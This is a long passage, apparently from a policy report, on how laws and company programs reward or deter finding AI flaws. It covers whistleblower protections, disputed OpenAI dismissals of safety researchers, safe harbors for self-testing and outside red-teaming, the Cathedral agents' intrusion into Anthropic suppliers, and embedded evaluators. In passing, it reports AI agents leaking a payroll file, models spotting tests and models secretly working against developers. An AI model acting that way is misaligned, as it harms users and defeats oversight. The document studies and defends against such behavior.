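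In 2026, months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives, apparently without success, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by members of Congress, which cites *The New York Times* and is described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). If the account is right, lack of foresight can't fully explain the missing monitoring. The warning reached people who had the authority to act on it but were also responsible for the launch.

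### What the law protects

US law has traditionally protected people who report legal violations, but a dangerous AI model may not break any law. Legislators have begun to close this gap, though each law covers only some staff and some subjects.

| Law | Whom it protects | Where they may report | What the report must concern | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Government, or a superior at work | A suspected breach of the law | In force |
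| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious AI risks | Attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside with authority to act | Specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Staff, contractors, applicants and former staff | The company, the authorities or, in some cases, the public | Breaches of the EU AI Act, among other laws | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
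| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Employees and contractors | Federal authorities, Congress or a superior | AI dangers to public safety or security, and breaches of federal law | Introduced in May 2025 |

SB 53 describes the reporting line in the most detail. A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously, give them monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, that person doesn't receive it. An employee who sues over a dismissal must show that a protected report contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

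SB 53's protections would not help the payroll contractor. He isn't an employee, and the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even a tester who works on catastrophic risk has to decide whether an odd result is serious enough to qualify before anyone has investigated it. A law that protected honest reports of any suspected flaw would do more to help uncover flaws, though it would also protect more trivial complaints.

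The EU directive would cover the contractor if he worked in Europe and reasonably believed the developer was breaking the AI Act. Companies must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond to its substance within three months. He could also go straight to the authorities, and since November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office has had an online tool for anonymous reports about AI developers. Going public is riskier, because the directive protects it only in cases such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act. The directive probably does little for an engineer fired by a US company in San Francisco, home to the jobs of many of the people who know most about these models.

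Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill, which has supporters in both parties. It would also stop employers from using contracts to make staff give up these rights. In October 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) still described Congress as inactive on AI. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

A different approach, which New York City is considering, is to pay whistleblowers. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes a proposal by Julie Menin, the speaker of the City Council, to give them part of any fine that an AI company pays after they report a violation. US financial regulators already award whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of a penalty when it exceeds $1 million. A large enough award could make up for a lost career, and it gives staff a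 reason to look for problems. But whistleblowers receive nothing unless the company has broken a law and paid a fine, so a tester who catches a flaw before release, when it is easiest to fix, would usually earn no award.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The reasons are still disputed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, says the inquiry began after a September article reported that the design of OpenAI's Astra model improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

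OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. According to Constantin, the company found that their chats with him were set to delete messages automatically. This makes the dispute very hard to settle, because neither side can show what the deleted messages said.

On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, along with their accounts of what the company had told them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the fullest report of both sides.

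| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations, with the implication that he had leaked secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was the technical contact for METR's investigation, and OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing |
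| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had needed the access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it |

Balesni called the reasons a pretext and wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter, they say he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also urge OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

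OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

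Both sides agree that the three worked on safety and were in contact with outside researchers, which was part of the job for at least Korbak. They also agree that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Wang accepts that she had access to the executive's inbox. The public doesn't know what information OpenAI believes the three passed on, whether it was relevant to safety, or which written rule they broke. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

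It would also help to know how OpenAI treats similar conduct by other staff. Its account is more believable if it has dismissed salespeople who discussed unreleased products in disappearing messages, and less believable than the researchers' if only safety researchers lose their jobs for this. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against people it finds troublesome.

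The researchers' legal position on their outside contacts looks weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, wrote in a post that Nolan quotes that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or to someone inside their company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to a private safety group, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. But the three also say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken at work. If any of them had warned a manager about a catastrophic risk and could show that the warning contributed to the dismissal, SB 53 would require OpenAI to prove that it would have dismissed that person anyway.

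Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had already called the dismissals outrageous before either side gave a full account. On October 29 he and 19 colleagues sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of November 13, according to Constantin. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the case to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI's November announcement of embedded evaluators suggests that it has not given up on outside assessment in general.

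### Why colleagues may go quiet even if OpenAI is right

Even if the three did break a clear rule, their former colleagues can't see which conversation or document led to the dismissals, so they have to guess which of their own contacts are safe. One of them might notice that a model forgets instructions in long sessions and want to ask a friend at METR whether other models do the same. If she thinks the call carries a 1 percent chance of losing her a job worth $3 million in pay and shares, its expected cost to her is $30,000, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If OpenAI would object to only one such call in ten, but staff can't tell which one, they may give up many of the other nine.

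She can't easily make the call safe by leaving out confidential details. To get a useful answer, she has to explain how the model shortens its record of a session, which OpenAI may consider confidential. The design described in the September article raises the same problem. A way of building models that hides more of their reasoning is valuable to competitors, but a safety researcher would also want to discuss it with others in the field.

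OpenAI can reasonably argue that a firm response to a real leak could protect the access that other safety staff depend on. If confidential designs leak through safety researchers, executives will show those researchers less, and people who can't see how a model works will find fewer of its flaws. The company had other reasons to worry about secrets, since the authorities arrested one of its engineers around that time on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. But a firm response protects access only if the staff know what the offence was.

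The three researchers say that their dismissals have made colleagues more cautious, and Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns could be next "without being told why." The researchers are not neutral, and nobody has measured the effect. In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, according to Free Press Journal. He described it as a harmless brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers. An employee who remembers both cases has seen colleagues lose their jobs after contact with outsiders, and in each case the two sides disagree about what was in the messages.

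Without revealing anything about the three, OpenAI could reduce the guesswork by publishing examples of what staff may discuss with outside researchers and naming someone who can approve a doubtful conversation in advance. The FAA's waiver similarly tells pilots beforehand which conduct forfeits protection. OpenAI could also have its board's safety committee review any dismissal of a safety researcher before it takes effect, so that executives the researcher has criticized don't make the final decision alone.

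### Staff who speak after leaving

Some employees wait until they have resigned to voice their concerns publicly. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Within days, several chief executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, said that AI development needed to slow down. On October 5, Coxon testified voluntarily before the New York City Council that he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this could end in human extinction.

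Coxon's testimony mostly concerned the industry's direction and culture. Newspapers call him a whistleblower, but the reports of the hearing mention no particular flaw that Anthropic had hidden. His most specific claim about discovering flaws, reported in Stan (2026), *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, was that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. If so, mistakes could build up in the software that developers use to test and monitor their models.

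Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. According to Izaguirre, Graham answered in general terms, saying that the company welcomed "smart regulation" and that everyone had to work relentlessly on the science of reducing risks. This answer neither confirms nor rebuts what Coxon said about code.

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who testified under subpoena, told the council that he had first tried to stop a deal with the Pentagon internally by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of the company, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. By his account, Google signed while its senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. The dispute was about a contract rather than a flaw in a model. Turner had reached the most senior person in his company, but he had no independent body to turn to when the deal went ahead.

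Chen (2026) reports in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin has invited current and former AI staff to contact the New York City Council, on the record or confidentially. A city council can hold hearings and pass local rules, but it has no engineers who can rerun a test. An employee who reports a suspected flaw to it would still need someone with access to the model to check whether the flaw is real.

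## Safe harbors for companies and researchers who search for flaws

Employees who test a product may fear their employer's reaction to a flaw, and the employer may fear the results too, because regulators and plaintiffs can use them against it. Outsiders who test the same product may lose their accounts or face legal threats from the company. A safe harbor is a law or promise that protects people or companies from such penalties if they follow stated rules when searching for flaws. Some US industries have had safe harbors for self-testing since the 1990s. Protection for outside AI researchers is newer and depends mostly on what each developer promises.

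### Lower fines for companies that audit themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has one of the best-studied safe harbor schemes, which it introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000. Suppose a paint factory reviews its own operations and finds that it should have installed a filter years ago. If an inspector had found this first, the factory would owe a fine with two parts, one based on how serious the violation was and one to take back what the factory saved by not buying the filter.

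Under the EPA's published policy, a company that meets nine conditions does not pay the part of the fine based on the seriousness of the violation. If it meets every condition except finding the violation through systematic checks, it pays a quarter of that part. The agency will also generally not recommend criminal prosecution.

In return, the factory has to report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, normally correct it within 60 days, and take steps to prevent a repeat. It gets no credit for violations that it found through monitoring the law already required, or that an inspector was about to find. EPA can still collect the money the factory saved by breaking the rule, so a company can't profit by ignoring a rule for years and then confessing. The policy also doesn't stop neighbors who breathed the fumes from suing.

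Violations that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent danger are ineligible for relief, as National Law Review notes. This exclusion could deter the companies with the most important findings, but the agency seldom applies it. Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and EHS Daily Advisor reports that the agency refused relief on this ground fewer than a dozen times. One of those cases involved an employee's death. Either the agency is lenient, or companies with serious violations rarely come forward.

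### Who confesses, and to what

In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with violations that the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned record-keeping or reporting than pollution.

Arithmetic can explain this pattern. Suppose the paint factory saved $200,000 by not installing the filter and would be fined another $500,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding out, keeping quiet costs the factory $70,000 on average. Confessing costs $200,000, even though the agency waives the whole $500,000. A factory that forgot to file a form might have saved $1,000 and face a further fine of $30,000. At the same odds, keeping quiet costs that factory $3,100 on average and confessing costs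 $1,000, so only the second factory saves money by confessing.

If inspectors had a 40 percent chance of finding the missing filter, staying silent would cost $280,000 and confessing would be cheaper. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found a similar effect in *Coerced Confessions* (2008). Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the agency had recently inspected them, taken action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities, which attract more attention, also disclosed more. A promise of leniency therefore seems to work best when a company already expects an inspection.

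These studies measure disclosure, which is weaker evidence of how hard anyone searched for violations. A plant manager who discloses a violation after an inspection may have known about it for years. In a later study, Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. This is encouraging, but better-run plants may have been more willing to disclose.

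Pfaff and Sanchirico had argued in an earlier paper that fines should depend on how hard a company investigated. A regulator usually can't see that effort, so they suggested using signs of it, such as how the company found the violation. The agency's smaller discount for chance discoveries works roughly this way. An AI regulator could likewise give little credit for disclosing a late form and much more for disclosing a dangerous ability that a developer found through months of elicitation. The regulator would still need to inspect some models itself, because a discount on fines gives a developer little reason to disclose if it expects nobody to check.

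### Test results that courts can't use

US law also protects some self-testing by keeping the results out of court. Since 1996, lenders have had this privilege when they test themselves for discrimination. For example, a bank might send a white tester and a Black tester with the same income to the same branch and compare what the loan officers tell them. If the results suggest discrimination, neither a rejected applicant nor a regulator can demand them for a fair-lending case, as long as the bank takes appropriate action to correct the likely violation.

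The privilege covers only tests that produce new information. If the bank studies its existing loan files, the analysis is not protected, and an applicant's lawyer can obtain the files and repeat it. The bank may also have to say whether it ran a test and what method it used. It loses the privilege if it publishes the results or relies on them in its defense.

Critics often object that such privileges hide known harm from its victims. The lending rule largely avoids this, because evidence that would have existed without the test stays available, and the bank can keep the new evidence private only if it acts on what the test found. A similar rule for AI would protect the 600 staged sessions in Vietnamese but not the log of the customer session in which the model emailed the payroll file. It would also need an exception for safety reports, because if publishing a result ended the protection,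 as it does for banks, developers would have a new reason to leave bad results out of their system cards.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 requires less of hospitals. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organization, a federally listed body that studies errors from many hospitals. The act then keeps the analysis out of most court cases. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a second dose of blood thinner by mistake, and the patient sues. Her lawyer can read the chart and question the nurse, but can't obtain the hospital's analysis of why nobody recorded the first dose. The act doesn't require the hospital to correct the problem or tell the patient about it.

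Hospitals can't always tell whether the act covers a document that serves two purposes. In 2017, Florida's highest court held that the act doesn't protect records that state law requires a hospital to keep. A hospital that uses a single report for the state and for its own learning therefore risks losing protection for the whole report, so it may keep the candid part separate or not write it down.

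HHS OIG found in 2019 that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Its chart reviews show that underreporting was still widespread 13 years after Congress passed the Patient Safety Act, though it might have been worse without the act. A legal privilege can reduce the fear of lawsuits, but it doesn't lead staff to report injuries they don't regard as harm.

### The Texas defense

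A Texas law on AI protects self-testing. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through feedback, testing such as red-teaming, or following state guidelines. The protection also covers violations found through an internal risk review if the company substantially follows a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the federal standards institute NIST.

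The defense directly rewards companies for looking for violations, which few laws do. It requires less than the environmental policy, because a company need not report or correct the violation. A company could argue that it owes nothing for a violation it found in testing and left in place, though a court might treat the later conduct as a new and deliberate violation. A separate part of the law gives every company 60 days to correct a violation after notice from the attorney general. Shook, Hardy & Bacon explain that to use that period, a company must document the correction and change its policies to prevent further violations.

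The defense may not matter much for unintended flaws, because a developer whose model drops a prohibition by accident didn't intend harm and so probably hasn't broken the law. The employees whose salaries leaked could still try to sue for negligence, and the Texas law doesn't protect the developer from such a suit.

| Scheme | What the company gains | What it has to do | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
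| Environmental audit policy | Loses all or three-quarters of the fine for seriousness | Report, correct and prevent a repeat | Money saved by the violation, and lawsuits by others |
| Lenders' self-test privilege | Keeps test results out of fair-lending cases | Correct likely violations | Loan files, and the fact that it ran a test |
| Patient safety act | Keeps its analysis of errors out of most court cases | Send the analysis to a listed organization | Charts and staff testimony |
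| Texas AI law | Avoids liability under that law | Find the violation by one of the listed routes | Private lawsuits, and claims under other laws |

None of these schemes would protect an AI developer from a delayed launch. Fines and lawsuits may be only a small part of D, the firm's cost when a test finds harm. If a finding would hold back a product worth $200 million, waiving a $1 million fine is unlikely to change the mind of an executive who would rather not know.

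### When the test itself is a crime

Some tests are illegal to run. A developer of an image model has good reason to check whether users can get it to generate images of child sexual abuse. But if the model generates one, the tester may have committed a serious crime by making it. US federal law has no exception for AI safety testing. It offers a defense to someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them, but that doesn't help a team that plans hundreds of attempts. Some entirely computer-generated images may be legal to possess in private, but a tester can't know in advance whether the model's images will be of that kind.

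Developers therefore test indirectly. They can check whether a model generates sexual images of adults and, separately, whether it generates realistic images of children. If it does both, they assume it could combine them. This identifies models that need safeguards, but it's a poor way to test the safeguards themselves, because testers can't make the requests that the safeguards are supposed to block.

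In November 2025, the UK government proposed using its Crime and Policing Bill to let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. The proposal also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The foundation had counted 426 reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024.

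The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but wanted to make testing compulsory. Permission removes an obstacle for developers that want to look for flaws and takes away the best excuse for not looking, but developers that would rather not know can still decline to apply.

In the United States, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill in 2025 to encourage developers to screen their training data for abuse imagery. It would give limited protection from liability to developers that follow federal guidance. Cleaner training data should make a model less able to produce such images. But the bill covers only training data, so developers would still be unable to test directly whether their models can produce them.

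### What outside researchers risk

Suppose the Vietnamese bookkeeper tells her nephew, a computer science student, about the payroll email. He opens an account, makes up a payroll file and spends long sessions trying to get the model to send it to a stranger. An automated filter flags this as attempted data theft. The developer closes his account, and he loses the access he needs for his thesis.

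*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the leading developers' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, had lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it reproduced scenes from films.

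Closing an outside researcher's account is a powerful penalty because AI models are hard to study without an account. Anyone can look at posts on most social networks, but only the person who asked can see a chatbot's answers. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers chose milder attacks or less sensitive subjects to avoid trouble, and that some shared their findings only with friends. They also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's researcher program.

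These observations come from informal conversations among people who want better access, so they can't show how many tests researchers dropped. They do explain why the total is hard to count, since a student who decides not to try something leaves even less of a trace than a manager who cuts a test from a plan.

Researchers also face legal risks. US computer-crime law prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, and a company can argue that someone who broke its terms had none. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and the policy was written with security holes in mind rather than harmful or biased answers. Copyright law also restricts bypassing technical locks. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on AI models, partly because it thought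 the main obstacles were companies' terms and account bans, which copyright law could not remove.

Lawsuits against AI safety researchers seem to be very rare, but accusations can worry people too. In February 2024, OpenAI told a court that *The New York Times* had paid someone to "hack" ChatGPT, by which it meant using prompts that broke OpenAI's terms to make the model reproduce articles. A doctoral student without the newspaper's money for lawyers might avoid a research topic that could draw such an accusation.

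### A legal and a technical safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two promises. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue anyone for good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would not suspend or restrict a researcher's account for that research. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue does not restore access to a suspended account.

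A developer might reasonably object that criminals will claim to be researchers. Suppose a filter catches 10,000 people trying to misuse a model and 50 people studying it. If the developer exempts anyone who claims to be a researcher, and only 2 percent of the misusers lie, it exempts 200 impostors along with the 50 researchers, so four out of five exempted accounts belong to people it wanted to stop.

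The paper mainly proposes vetting people before they start. The developer could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts qualify, which would also stop it from favoring researchers who are likely to praise it. A developer that won't give up that decision could at least explain each suspension and offer a proper appeal. Neither arrangement would help the bookkeeper, who found the flaw while doing her job and doesn't belong to a university.

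*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard flaw report that states which version of the system the finder used, what happened, how to reproduce it and how serious or widespread the problem seems. For the payroll flaw, the report would give the model version, the language, the length of the session and the number of attempts that failed. A developer could act on these details much more easily than on "some loss of instructions in long non-English sessions."

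They also want developers to run disclosure programs that accept a wide range of flaws, and they propose a shared center to pass reports to everyone affected. If the student reports the flaw to only one developer, competitors' models with the same flaw may go on losing prohibitions for months. A center can forward the report so that the student doesn't have to open accounts at five companies and read five sets of rules.

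HackerOne, which runs bug bounties that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, has turned part of this into standard wording, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. It announced the statement in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026) and lists both papers among the recommendations behind it. A company that adopts the statement promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass technical protections on the AI system, and exempts them from terms of service that would interfere with the research. However, the statement doesn't rule out an automatic ban, and it protects only research on the systems of companies that have adopted it.

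### Which flaws companies want to hear about

Many companies that sell AI give people no obvious place to report flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists. They searched each vendor's website and the main bug bounty platforms for a disclosure policy, and found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36 percent). Only 48 (18 percent) had a policy that mentioned AI flaws.

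Those that did mention AI usually wanted problems that resemble ordinary security holes:

| Type of flaw | How often vendors' policies accept it |
|---|---|
| Extracting a copy of the model | 90% |
| Prompt injection, in which hidden text gives the model new instructions | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucination, meaning invented facts | 17% |

Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures. Most involved harmful content, which many of the policies exclude. Vendors also tended to clarify their policies on a problem after researchers had studied it or the public had experienced it.

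Companies have some good reasons for these exclusions. A security hole usually has a definite fix, while a model's tendency to produce false statements may not, and paying for every report of a false answer would be too expensive. But companies could welcome such reports without paying for them. The study covers what vendors published, not how they treat people who report flaws, and many of the 264 vendors make small applications. The companies that train models were typically among the clearest about what they accept.

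The largest developers still draw the line in much the same place:

| Program | What it accepts | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bug bounty, May 2026 policy | Security flaws in its infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, but it invites reports by email |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Abuse and safety risks that need not be security flaws | General jailbreaks without demonstrable harm are out of scope |
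| OpenAI's bio bug bounty | Ways around its biological safeguards | Selected applicants only, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google's AI reward program, October 2025 | Security flaws and some kinds of abuse | Jailbreaks and bad content go through product feedback, without a reward |

OpenAI (2026) has gone furthest toward paying for flaws that aren't security holes. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*, the company may also reward reports of other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a definite fix. The lost prohibition could well qualify. OpenAI's bio bounty covers a more dangerous subject, but its non-disclosure agreement may keep researchers from warning anyone else if they disagree with the company about how serious a finding is, though there is a real case for secrecy about biological weapons.

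Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, "in our sole determination," make a good-faith effort to follow its policy. Jailbreaks are outside the program, so it isn't clear that the promise covers someone who looks for them and reports them by email. Anthropic also doesn't promise to leave researchers' accounts open. It asks them to tell nobody about a security flaw until it confirms in writing that they may, but it sets no deadline for itself, so a researcher who gets no answer has to either stay silent or give up the safe harbor. Google Project Zero, by contrast, holds vendors to its 90-day limit.

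### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

A dispute that became public in October 2026 shows how much can depend on who defines good faith. In *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Chowdhary (2026) reports that Cathedral, a security startup, had sent AI agents to look for weaknesses under Anthropic's disclosure program. The agents got in through third-party software that Anthropic uses for sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

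Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems. It said that customers' conversations, source code and model weights were never exposed, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its data access to the absolute minimum.

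Under Anthropic's May policy, if it still applied, researchers must not exploit a weakness further than needed to prove it exists. They must avoid deliberately reading communications, keep no data and report any data they come across. Opening one salary record might be enough to prove that an attacker could read them all. Without knowing what Cathedral's agents opened and why, it is much harder to judge whether Cathedral also needed to see internal messages about advanced models. A company can call almost any proof excessive to discredit an embarrassing finding, and an intruder can defend almost any snooping as necessary to prove a flaw.

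Cathedral's motives complicate the argument, because it sells AI security tools and benefits from headlines about its agents. Yildirim notes that one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly played a part in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic's policy presumes good faith only if researchers test solely to find vulnerabilities and report them to the company. Few security companies could honestly meet that standard, since most also want customers. Judging researchers by what they did, such as how much data they opened and whether they reported all of it, would be more useful.

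Alex Stamos, security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the report for *The Washington Post* and thought it had identified a significant problem, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). He said that managing outside software is hard for every company but that Anthropic could have done it better. Anthropic closed the exposed routes and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. It found no sign that anyone else had used the same weaknesses.

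Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the suppliers' products. The change matters legally because Anthropic can forgive an intrusion into its own systems but can't give permission on a supplier's behalf. HackerOne's statement and *Safe Harbor*, a model policy from the disclose.io project, both say explicitly that they don't bind third parties. If Cathedral tested a supplier's servers without the supplier's permission, the supplier could object even if Anthropic welcomed the findings.

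A few practical changes would reduce disputes over whether a researcher kept to the rules. Researchers could run their agents through a system that logs every file the agents open and keeps a copy of the log that neither side can alter. The program could set a limit in advance, such as three records from each system, and require a phone call before anyone exceeds it. Companies could also ask suppliers to join the same safe harbor when signing contracts with them. An outside arbiter could settle any remaining disputes. Anthropic's policy currently leaves that decision to Anthropic, even though the finding embarrasses the company.

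## Outside evaluators with access inside the company

Cathedral learned about Anthropic's systems by breaking into them. A developer can also invite outsiders to examine unreleased models, training records and internal tests.

An embedded evaluator usually loses nothing when a test goes badly, because she owns no shares in the developer and has no launch date to meet. In the economic model above, the developer loses D after a bad result, and D can be large enough to make it refuse even a free test. The evaluator doesn't share that loss, so she has no reason to drop the 600 long sessions in Vietnamese from her plan. She may be tempted to exaggerate, because a striking discovery would make her better known. It therefore helps if developers can reply to a report and other evaluators can repeat the important tests.

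Outsiders have tested AI models for years. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and outsiders tested GPT-5 for deception and hacking, among other things. But outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before launch. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons why this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo argues that testing final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.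 An evaluator inside OpenAI might at least have asked why monitoring wasn't running on the model involved.

### How the company's incentives return

A finding still hurts the developer once the evaluator reports it, so the developer has a reason to control the evaluation. In the payroll case, it could pick a team that tests only in English. It could ask a better team a narrow question, such as whether the model still fills in spreadsheets correctly after six hours, and get a true but useless answer. It could remove the failure rate from the report on the grounds that it is confidential. It could also publish the full report but never invite the evaluator back.

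An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften her report without being asked. Suppose each assessment is worth $500,000 to her organization after costs, and the chance of another is 90 percent after a mild report and 50 percent after a harsh one. The harsh report then costs the organization $200,000 on average. Working for free doesn't remove the problem, because a nonprofit that studies unreleased models needs developers to give it access, and losing that access may hurt it more than losing a fee.

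### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an inspector comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their air and water pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the auditor directly.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative with the regulator's help, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. At those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements soon afterwards, and the auditors knew this in advance.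 In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if many of them started from the answer the client wanted. Fees were also so low that some auditors probably skipped the measurements. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more truthful at the plants that had not hired them, so differences in honesty between auditors can't explain the result.

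The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations under the new rules, with most of the drop coming from the heaviest polluters. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, this drop would move a plant from the middle to about the 42nd percentile. Better reports seem to have mattered because the regulator could use them to act against the worst cases. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

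The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A developer that stopped paying its evaluators directly but changed nothing else might see a much smaller effect.

Pollution is also easier to check than an AI model. Two competent technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest teams searching a model for unknown flaws may find completely different flaws. A regulator could still repeat some of an evaluator's tests, or check whether the evaluator finds a flaw planted in a model. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because few organizations can do this work and an expert on biological weapons is a poor choice to examine a monitoring system.

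### Six days at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face breach: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked with them under contract. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation unusually frankly.

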